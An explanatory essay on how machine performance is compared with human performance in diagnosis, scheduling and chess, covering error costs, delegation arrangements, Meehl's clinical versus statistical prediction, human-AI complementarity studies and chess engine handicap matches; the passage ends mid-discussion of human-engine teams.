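# Can machines outperform people at diagnosis, scheduling and games, and should they then make the decisions?

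## What it means to outperform a person and to delegate a decision

Computer programs now do many tasks that once required trained human judgement. They propose diagnoses from scans and case notes, draw up staff rosters and delivery routes, and play board games against professionals. For many of these tasks, researchers or companies report that the program outperforms the people who normally do the work. Hospitals, courts, employers and transport operators then have to choose how much of the decision-making to delegate.

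Whether a machine does a task better than a person is largely a factual question that a well-made test can answer. Letting the machine make the decision is a question of authority, which depends only partly on test scores. It also depends on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it and who is responsible for it. Headlines often combine the two questions. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) describes test performance in its title, then claims in the line beneath that machines "could do more to assist human doctors" if people let them.

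Organisations routinely separate ability from authority, as when an employee who could do a task alone still needs a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to software at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their reviewers assess what a system can do, which sets a ceiling, and then decide separately what it may do, based on the possible impact, whether its actions can be reversed, and who is accountable. A very capable system can therefore be given less freedom than a weaker one that works within a narrow scope. The paper contrasts a program that commits changes to a code repository, where someone can undo them, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant, which can't be reversed.

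Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar argument about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. With the same model, tools and surroundings, a developer can give the user any of five roles, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who mostly watches. Better performance is still a reason to delegate more, but it isn't the only reason that counts.

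### The parts of a performance claim

Any claim that a machine outperforms people needs a task, a set of cases, a reference answer, a human comparison group and a measure, because changing any of these can change which performs better. The news headline *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) specifies the task (diagnosis), the kind of case (complex) and the comparison group (generalist doctors). It omits what counted as the correct diagnosis and how performance was scored.

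The task used to compare a machine with a person is usually narrower than the person's job. For example, the test may be to name a disease from a written case summary, but a doctor also has to work out what to ask the patient and what to examine.

The choice of cases matters as much. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should contain, including where and how the researchers found their patients and whether they took them consecutively, at random or by convenience. If all the participants without the disease are healthy volunteers, the study doesn't show whether the test can distinguish the disease from conditions that resemble it, and the test's accuracy in a clinic may be quite different. For AI systems, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah,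 Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items on matters such as dataset handling and algorithmic bias.

The reference answer is the outcome or expert verdict against which researchers score both person and machine, and its source differs by field. In diagnosis, it is ideally a disease confirmed later, by biopsy or by following the patient over time. That confirmation can be wrong. Bossuyt and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition, and reserve the term "gold standard" for a method free of error. Where no later confirmation exists, researchers use expert verdicts, and a machine that makes the same mistakes as the experts has those mistakes scored as correct.

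Schedules are judged against a stated objective rather than a hidden fact. A planner chooses the objective, such as the least overtime or the fewest late deliveries, and the constraints that every plan must respect. One plan beats another if it respects the constraints and scores better on the objective. This comparison is exact, but it covers only what somebody wrote down. If the constraints omit the rule that a trainee nurse should not be alone on a ward at night, the program's best roster may be one that no ward manager would use.

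The rules of a game determine who has won. Checkmate ends a chess game whether a person or a machine delivers it, so it is easy to establish that chess engines, the programs that play the game, are better than people. Winning under the rules is also all the player is trying to achieve. A hospital that scores well on a test of diagnosis has achieved much less of its aim, because the patient still needs the right treatment.

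Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complain that reports of machines beating humans often omit how many people took part, how expert they were and how much they differed from one another. They examined one claim about image classification that relied on a single human annotator. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes part of the contradiction between headlines about human and machine ability to the same problem, because "human-level" depends on who took the test and which questions were on it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report any important difference between the test given to people and the test given to the machine. Developers with no human comparison should explain why and offer another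 way to interpret the score.

Whom a machine should be compared with depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That is sensible for measuring general ability but of little use to a hospital, which needs to know how the machine compares with the clinician who would otherwise see the patient.

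Equal conditions can also make a comparison less realistic. Cowley and colleagues point out that people bring outside knowledge to a task (a driver who can read street signs has a better idea of where pedestrians will appear) and that people tire while algorithms do not. They advise experimenters to control for such differences unless the differences are the object of study. This gives a clean comparison of one skill. But a doctor who has to work without colleagues, reference books or a physical examination is not working as doctors normally do, so outperforming that doctor is weak evidence that a machine would outperform doctors in a clinic.

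### Why the more accurate decider can be the worse one

Comparisons between machines and people most often mislead because of the measure they use. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a decider gets right, is the most common measure in the machine-learning papers surveyed in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* by Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025). It combines two different abilities, sensitivity (the share of positive cases correctly flagged) and specificity (the share of negative cases correctly cleared).

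An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. Of 1,000 people, 20 are ill. A doctor finds 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms, while a machine finds 14 and raises 29. The last column adds the rule of telling everyone they are well, which takes no skill.

| | Doctor | Machine | Clear everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Ill people missed | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| False alarms among the 980 healthy | 98 | 29 | 0 |
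| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Total cost if a miss equals 50 false alarms | 198 | 329 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms | 118 | 89 | 200 |

When a disease is rare, almost everyone is healthy, so a decision-maker can be right most of the time by not diagnosing people. A machine may be more accurate than a doctor, but a useless rule that diagnoses no one can be more accurate than both.

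The remedy is to attach a cost to each kind of error. Let one false alarm cost 1 unit and one missed illness cost *k* units. The total cost is then *k* times the number of misses, plus the number of false alarms. For a future patient from the same population, where *p* is the share of people who are ill, the expected cost is

*k* × *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the doctor's errors add up to 2 × 50 + 98 = 198 and the machine's to 6 × 50 + 29 = 329, so the machine makes much worse decisions even though it is more accurate. If a miss does only as much harm as 10 false alarms, the totals are 118 and 89, and the machine makes better decisions. The totals are equal when a miss does as much harm as 17.25 false alarms, because the machine misses four more ill people than the doctor but spares 69 healthy people a false alarm,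 and 69 divided by 4 is 17.25.

Judging performance by accuracy amounts to setting *k* at 1. Flores and colleagues object that this is rarely defensible, since in criminal sentencing, for example, it treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, a miss may lead to death, while a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently. How bad a miss is, then, is partly a value judgement. When a machine makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, the claim that it "does better" depends on that judgement, and someone other than the machine's developer may be the right person to make it.

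Many machines produce a probability, and a person or a rule then picks the cut-off above which the case counts as positive. If the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the people given a 10% risk are ill, the framework of Flores and colleagues puts the least harmful cut-off at 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. That is about 2% when a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms and about 9% when it is as bad as 10. The machine in the example may therefore be a good machine with a badly chosen cut-off. With a lower cut-off, it would find more of the ill and alarm more of the healthy. To tell whether it beats the doctor for a given *k*, we would need to compare them across a range of cut-offs.

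The choice between doctor and machine also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people are ill, and that doctor and machine each have the same sensitivity and specificity as before. For the doctor to be the better choice, a miss now has to be only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 17.25 times, and it is for almost any serious disease. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both vary with the setting, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had.

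### Advice, veto and full delegation

Suppose the machine does come out ahead. There are still several ways to use it, and three arrangements cover most of them.

Under advice, the machine recommends and a person decides, as when a navigation app proposes a route and the driver chooses where to turn. Under a veto, the machine decides unless a person stops it. For example, a smartwatch that detects a hard fall may call the emergency services unless the wearer cancels in time. Under full delegation, the machine decides alone, as an airbag does. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) groups airbags with anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as devices that have to act too fast for human intervention.

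Engineers have long used finer scales. The best known, which Shneiderman reprints, is the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 4 the computer suggests one alternative, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves; both are forms of advice. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human afterwards. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the newer terms human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, which correspond roughly to advice, veto and full delegation.

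Shneiderman reprints the ten levels of automation to criticize them. He argues that they teach designers that more automation must mean less human control, even though a good camera offers plenty of both. His objection is reasonable for tools, but for a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to call a patient back for a biopsy, either a person or a machine must still make the final choice, and it should be clear which.

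Two aviation systems guard against flying into the ground but divide the decision differently between pilot and machine. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes the ground-proximity warning, which sounds the words "pull up!" and leaves the response to the pilot. Pilots often perform worse under such an alarm, and an error can cause a crash. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that is replacing it flies the aircraft clear if the pilot does not act. The older system only gives advice, while the newer one falls between a veto and full delegation, depending on whether the pilot has time to intervene.

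Different parts of a job can have different arrangements. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes limits such as "recommend but do not approve", or placing a hold on an airline fare without buying the ticket. The system acts within these limits, must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter upwards or abstain outside them. The test for acting without asking becomes stricter as the possible consequences become more severe. A hospital could similarly let a machine clear the plainly normal scans by itself and only advise on the others.

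### Terms for people and machines together

A machine has a *machine advantage* when it makes fewer or less serious errors working alone than a person working alone on the same cases. *Augmentation* means that a person with the machine does better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the machine alone. *Synergy* means that the person and machine together do better than either alone. The last two definitions follow *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024).

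A doctor working with a machine can achieve augmentation without synergy. In the example above, when a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the doctor alone has a weighted error score of 118 and the machine alone has 89. If the doctor looks at the machine's output before deciding and the score falls to 100, that is augmentation, and a hospital could truthfully announce that AI had improved its doctors' decisions. On this measure, however, the decisions would be worse than the machine's alone. Synergy would require a score below 89, and a good doctor and a good machine do not automatically meet the formal conditions for it.

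Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that most people who talk about the promise of combining humans with AI mean synergy, since otherwise they would use the better of the two. Augmentation is the more useful standard where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation. An experiment can test for synergy only if it scores the person alone, the machine alone and the pair, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, urge researchers to compare the pair with each alone.

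An *override* is a person's decision to depart from what the machine recommended or chose. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the person's own judgement would have been right. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows the machine, as when a driver follows the navigation app onto a closed road. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark.

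The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and that the system's design help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it. Having the power to override does not guarantee that people will use it well, and the number of overrides is little evidence of whether they do. A low number could mean that the machine is nearly always right or that staff have stopped checking.

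## Theory: when a human check improves on a more accurate machine

A doctor who checks a machine's diagnoses will correct some of its mistakes but also change some answers that were right. If the machine is more accurate than she is, her changes may do more harm than good. Psychologists were arguing about this problem before hospitals had computers.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the argument in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. A clinician weighs the evidence in his head, while a statistical rule turns the same evidence into a prediction by a fixed procedure, based on how earlier cases turned out. The rule can be very simple. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one that the sociologist Ernest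 Burgess built for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. It scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Meehl concluded that when a question has only a few possible answers, and clinician and rule have the same information, the rule will do at least as well as the clinician. Later reviews have mostly supported him. Many clinicians objected that people are not statistics. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because his behaviour has its own causes. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of objection well by pointing out that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from their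 previous patients either.

Recht gives a short mathematical argument for Meehl's result. He sorts people into groups whose recorded data are identical. A predictor with only those data must treat everyone in a group alike, so the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. If 30% of a group reoffend, and predictions are scored by the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the best prediction for each member is 30%. Counting past cases gives a good estimate of that figure, provided the future resembles the past. Often it doesn't, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. He calls the contest "rigged" because judging predictions by their average score more or less guarantees that statistics will win.

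The argument applies only when the person and the rule have the same data. Meehl himself gave the standard example of a person who knows something the rule does not. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that should ignore the table.

### Why one broken leg does not justify many overrides

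Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but he proposed keeping score of the cases in which they claimed to know better. If their record in those cases was still worse than the table's, he would ignore them, and so "always the actuary will have the final word".

Simple arithmetic supports him. The prediction that Glotz will go to the cinema is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. If a friend overrides it on 30 Fridays, including all ten when it is wrong, she also replaces 20 correct predictions with wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides a machine more than twice as often as it errs must reduce its accuracy, even if she catches every mistake.

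A relevant fact missing from the machine's data must also be strong evidence to justify overruling the machine. Before the friend learns anything else, the odds that Glotz will go are 9 to 1. To make staying at home the better guess, she needs a clue that is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays at home as on the Fridays he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. If she has noticed only that he looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often on the Fridays he stays in, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. He still has an 82% chance of going, so she should keep the machine's prediction.

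This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an illness instead does as much harm as ten false alarms, a doctor who changes the machine's "well" to "ill" does more good than harm if she is right in more than 1 in 11 cases. To change "ill" to "well", she has to be right in more than 10 in 11. A hospital could therefore sensibly make it easy for doctors to change "well" to "ill" and hard to do the reverse.

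### Counting right and wrong overrides

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turned Meehl's scorekeeping into a general theory. They consider a yes-or-no question that a person answers first, then answers again after seeing the machine's answer. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of the seven medical studies they reanalysed.

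| Person at first | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

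Their main result for a more accurate machine assumes that when the person and the machine give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision. The pair then does better than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. Each right override adds one correct decision to the machine's score, and each wrong override removes one. If the balance is positive, the pair beats the machine, and therefore also the person, who is less accurate than the machine.

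In the knee study, 12 radiologists made 1,548 decisions about MRI scans. Their first answers were right 76% of the time, the machine's 80% and their final decisions 77%. When they disagreed with the machine and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, a net loss of 36. They also abandoned 11 correct answers on which they and the machine agreed, and corrected one mistake they shared with it, for a further net loss of ten. Together, these losses account for all 46 fewer correct decisions the pair made than the machine. Seeing the machine's answers helped the radiologists slightly, but the pair was still less accurate than the machine alone, so this is augmentation without synergy.

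The radiologists could have gained a lot by choosing better when they disagreed with the machine. There were 507 disagreements, and if the radiologists had chosen the right side every time, about 95% of the final decisions would have been correct. Campagner and colleagues call such failures a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct a machine because it is strong. The knee data don't fit that description well, because the radiologists stuck to their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements. Their problem was telling which disagreements were worth insisting on. The counts don't separate missed injuries from false alarms, so they can't show whether the overrides would look better if misses were penalized heavily.

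In the colorectal study, the endoscopists and the machine did better together than either did alone. Across 10,580 decisions about video clips of bowel lesions, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, the machine 73%, and the pair 80%. Because the people were more accurate than the machine here, the theory's main requirement changes to a gain from the cases in which they switched to the machine's answer. They did gain, with 827 right switches and 540 wrong ones. They were also usually right when they rejected the machine's answer and kept their own, with 954 right decisions and 251 wrong ones.

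Synergy is possible even when people reject most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. In another of the studies, on ulcerative colitis, when doctors were wrong and the machine was right, the doctors rejected its advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The pair still did slightly better than the doctors alone, who did better than the machine. This was because the doctors were right more often than wrong, both when they overrode the machine and when they switched to its answer.

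Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the people were more accurate than the machine. In the other four, the machine was more accurate and the doctors did not improve on it. This is discouraging, but seven studies are too few to be conclusive, and five of them, including the knee study, used a simulated machine. A simulated machine may be as accurate as a real product but make different mistakes, and the theory depends on which mistakes the machine makes.

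### When person and machine share the same evidence

When a doctor and a machine both flag a patient, how much the second flag adds depends on whether it rests on independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. A second flag based on independent evidence raises it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who counts the smudge twice will treat many healthy people.

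Amin and colleagues built a model of this mistake. Person and machine each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging small clues from a common pool. The *information overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person then combines the two estimates as though they had no clues in common. The quality of an estimate is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means smaller errors. If *b* is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* that of the person's clues, *m* that of the machine's and *λ* the overlap, the average squared error of the person with the machine is

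1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*², where *T* = *b* + *h* + *m*.

The first part is the error the person would make if the clues were separate, and the second is the error that the overlap adds. The next table applies the formula with *b* and *h* both equal to 1 and an overlap of 60%. It also shows how well the person would do if she allowed correctly for the shared clues.

| Precision of machine's clues | Error of person alone | Error of pair, double counting | Error of pair, no double counting | Error of machine alone |
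|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

A person who double-counts does slightly worse when she sees a weak machine's answer than she does alone, so it would be better not to show it to her. If the machine is as good as she is, the pair does better than either alone. Once the machine is much better than she is, her mistakes in combining the estimates outweigh the benefit of her extra clues, and the machine does best alone. With these numbers, that happens when the machine's precision reaches about 1.21, so she can still improve on a machine that is slightly better than she is. If the overlap is 30%, the threshold is about 2.19.

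The size of the overlap determines which of these stages occur. Below 50%, even a weak machine helps the person, and the pair does best until the machine is strong enough to work alone. At higher overlaps, the machine does harm in an early stage. Above an upper limit (75% with the numbers used here), the pair is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the machine becomes more accurate than she is, and the machine should decide alone from then on.

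Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" if machines keep improving and people do not get better at using them. The second condition matters because, in their model, a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something. Training or a display that separates new evidence from old could therefore postpone the changeover, but this might not be worth much. In the last row of the table, a person who combines the evidence perfectly reduces the error only from 0.400 to 0.397, and a hospital might reasonably decide that such a gain does not justify a doctor's time.

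In the model, the clues available to the machine also limit how precise it can become, and some of the person's clues, such as what she sees at the bedside, may be unavailable to it. Suppose that, in the case with 30% overlap, the machine has a precision of 2 once it has used every clue it can get. That is below the 2.19 at which automation wins, so the pair always outperforms the machine alone. Automation is therefore inevitable only if the machine's pool of information is large enough or keeps growing. It may well keep growing as hospitals record more of what happens to patients, but that prediction does not follow from the mathematics.

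A more serious limitation is that the model excludes "broken-leg" cases, in which one rare fact settles the answer. Every clue carries the same small amount of information, and the extension to unequal clues requires that no single clue dominate. The model also assumes that the person blends the two estimates in the same way every time, whereas a sensible checker would accept most of the machine's answers and step in only when she knew something decisive. The model therefore describes routine second opinions on shared evidence well, but it is much less informative about whether to keep someone on hand for rare emergencies.

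### Dividing the cases instead of checking them

A hospital could avoid double counting by having either the doctor or the machine decide each case without consulting the other. Computer scientists call one version of this *learning to defer*. David Madras and colleagues proposed a method in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed another in 2020. Amin and colleagues describe the machine in this approach as passing some cases to a person without sharing its information about them. Ideally, each case goes to whichever of the two has the lower expected loss, meaning the average harm from errors on cases of that kind.

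Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans and all errors are equally harmful. In 200 of the scans, a metal implant makes the machine less accurate.

| | 800 ordinary scans | 200 scans with implants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 5% | 30% | 100 |
| Doctor's error rate | 12% | 15% | 126 |
| Errors if each takes its better group | 40 (machine) | 30 (doctor) | 70 |

The machine is more accurate overall, but the hospital makes even fewer errors by giving the doctor the scans with implants. She also reads only 200 scans instead of 1,000. The rule can account for her time. If the hospital valued the time for one reading at a fifth of an error, her expected loss on a scan with an implant would rise from 0.15 to 0.35. That exceeds the machine's 0.30, so the machine should read every scan.

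Deferral works well for weaknesses that somebody has already identified. It helps less with a broken leg, because the doctor can't use a decisive fact about an ordinary scan she never sees. The method also assumes that her error rate stays the same when her work changes. A doctor who sees only difficult scans might get better at them with practice, or might get tired and do worse. The hospital also needs past cases with the doctor's answer, the machine's answer and the correct answer. After dividing the work, it should still send her a random sample of ordinary scans, because otherwise it would stop collecting her answers on them.

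### Why confidence is not enough

When a doctor and a machine disagree, following whichever is more confident is not, in general, a safe substitute for collecting this data. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning the doctor's and machine's probabilities into a yes-or-no answer is, in some circumstances, less accurate than the worse of the two deciders, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is true even if both give well-calibrated probabilities.

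A small invented example with 90 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Machine's probability of illness | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% | 90% | 70 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 2 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives 80 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 72 of them are; she gives another 10 a 20% chance, and two of them are. The machine's figures are the same. Working alone, each is right about 80 of the 90 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, and because 90% is a more confident estimate than 20%, the rule classes all 20 as ill. It is wrong about 16 of them and so right about only 74 of the 90. Averaging the probabilities gives each disputed patient a 55% chance of being ill, which leads to the same 16 errors.

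Someone who had studied past disagreements would do the opposite and declare every disputed patient well, which is right for 86 of the 90. Only a person who knew how the two sets of errors were related could achieve this synergy. Each decider's probabilities are reliable on average, but not among the cases where the other decider disagrees.

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not show that following the more confident decider usually fails. Collaboration can work well when errors are independent or when there are data on both deciders together. Peng and colleagues find one exception that needs no such data, which is that it is safe to follow a calibrated decider that is completely certain. Even 95% confidence is not enough. They suggest giving either the person or the machine the main authority and asking the other to correct only obvious mistakes, which is very close to Meehl's broken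 leg. In practice, people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital would still need to check how often its doctors were right when they said they were certain.

### Finding out which errors occur

Whether a hospital's doctors should overrule its machine depends on which cases each of them gets wrong. These results don't show that, and two equally accurate machines can make mistakes on completely different cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what a person can safely do when she does not know how good the machine is. If its predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to hers, she can adjust her forecast slightly towards whatever the machine adds and be sure of doing better on average than alone. If their errors tend to go in the same direction,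 she has that guarantee only when the machine is accurate enough, or she is inaccurate enough, to offset the overlap.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. People and models tended to err in the same direction, which makes it harder for a human check to improve on the machine. Instructing the models to focus on factors others might have missed made the errors less similar but did not reliably remove the similarity. Shared errors may partly explain why most experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no synergy.

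Even good data on past errors have limits. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy can be measured only after the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the machine for her current patient. They add that a poor doctor and a poor machine can achieve synergy and still make bad decisions together, and that the usual measure doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it took to achieve. A past record may also stop applying when the developer updates the machine or staff change how they use it. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors improve on its machine should record the machine's answer, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis, and start a new count after every major update.

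## Contests with fixed rules: chess, Go and quiz shows

Chess players have long written down every move, so anyone can replay an old game with a stronger program to find the mistakes. This should make it easier in chess than almost anywhere else to measure how far machines are ahead and whether people can still improve on them. Hospitals would need similar records to make the same comparison.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

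A chess engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. At some depth it stops and gives each position a score, usually measured in pawns. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The number of positions grows very fast. With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking ahead two moves by each side produces about 1.5 million positions.

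Most of the 1.5 million positions don't affect which move the engine chooses. Suppose it has worked out that move A leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead. If the first reply it examines to move B leaves it a whole pawn behind, it can drop B at once, because the opponent could always choose that reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. If the engine examines the best moves first, it has to score only about 2,400 positions to reach the same decision. Engines also skip lines of play that merely look bad, which saves more time but can make them miss a sacrifice that gives an advantage later.

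For decades programmers wrote the scoring rules for chess programs by hand, with nine points for a queen, one for a pawn, and bonuses for features such as a well-protected king. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined such rules with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won their first match 4–2 in 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence about which was the better player, and IBM retired the machine without a rematch.

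Nobody needs to rely on that match any more, partly because engines have since learned to score positions better than programmers' hand-written rules could. Stockfish, a free engine that usually wins the computer championships, began scoring positions with a neural network (a program that adjusts its own numerical settings as it trains on examples) in version 12, released in September 2020. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions against other engines. In its fastest games, the two previous upgrades added 46 and 29 rating points, and version 12 added 168. In its slowest games, version 12 added only 90, perhaps because a deeper search makes up for some of the faults in a cruder evaluation.

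Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten rules entirely in version 16.1, in 2024. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela learned by playing against itself. Its network also picks out moves worth examining, so Leela can play well while searching far fewer positions than Stockfish.

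### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected score. A win counts 1 and a draw ½, and a player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's.

In March 2026, Computer Chess Index rated Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on the speed of play. *Alireza Firouzja wins Quantbox Chennai Grand Masters 2026* (2026), a tournament report by the International Chess Federation (FIDE), lists Nodirbek Abdusattorov as its highest-rated player, at 2766. His rating is 861 points below Stockfish's middle figure of 3627, so the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^2.15), or about 0.7%. He would be expected to score one point in 143 games, for example from two draws and 141 losses.

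This figure is less precise than it looks. Nastasio (2018) warned in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that engine ratings come from games against other engines, so they may not be comparable with human ratings. Handicap games avoid this problem because people and engines play each other. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and a handicap that makes the match even gives a rough measure of the gap in strength.

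Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs versions of the chess program Leela for handicap games on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave him a knight in a match of blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. He also lost, 9½–4½, when it gave him a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50 while playing a rook down. For a larger handicap, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Many tried, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to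 14.

People do much better against chess engines when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes 14 games against Leela in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang had an extra knight. He drew four and lost six of the ten fastest games, then won one and drew three of the other four. Benjamin played eight slow games with the same advantage. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the score as 4–3 to Benjamin before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match. After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated that an extra knight makes slow chess an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2600. Some of the blitz results therefore reflect how little time the human players had, but even with hours to think, a strong grandmaster still seems to need about an extra knight to compete evenly.

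The handicap games also show that the best move depends on the opponent. In the discussion of Benjamin's match, Kaufman (2025) explained that giving Leela more time would have made it play worse. A deep search finds that every line loses against perfect play, so the engine picks the line that would last longest against another engine. A shallower search makes it more likely to choose a move that a person will probably answer badly.

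### Does a person still add anything to an engine?

Kasparov responded to Deep Blue by inventing a form of chess in which people use engines openly. In 1998 he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov drew a match of this "advanced chess" 3–3 in León, Spain. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their win to how they questioned the engines and checked one against another.

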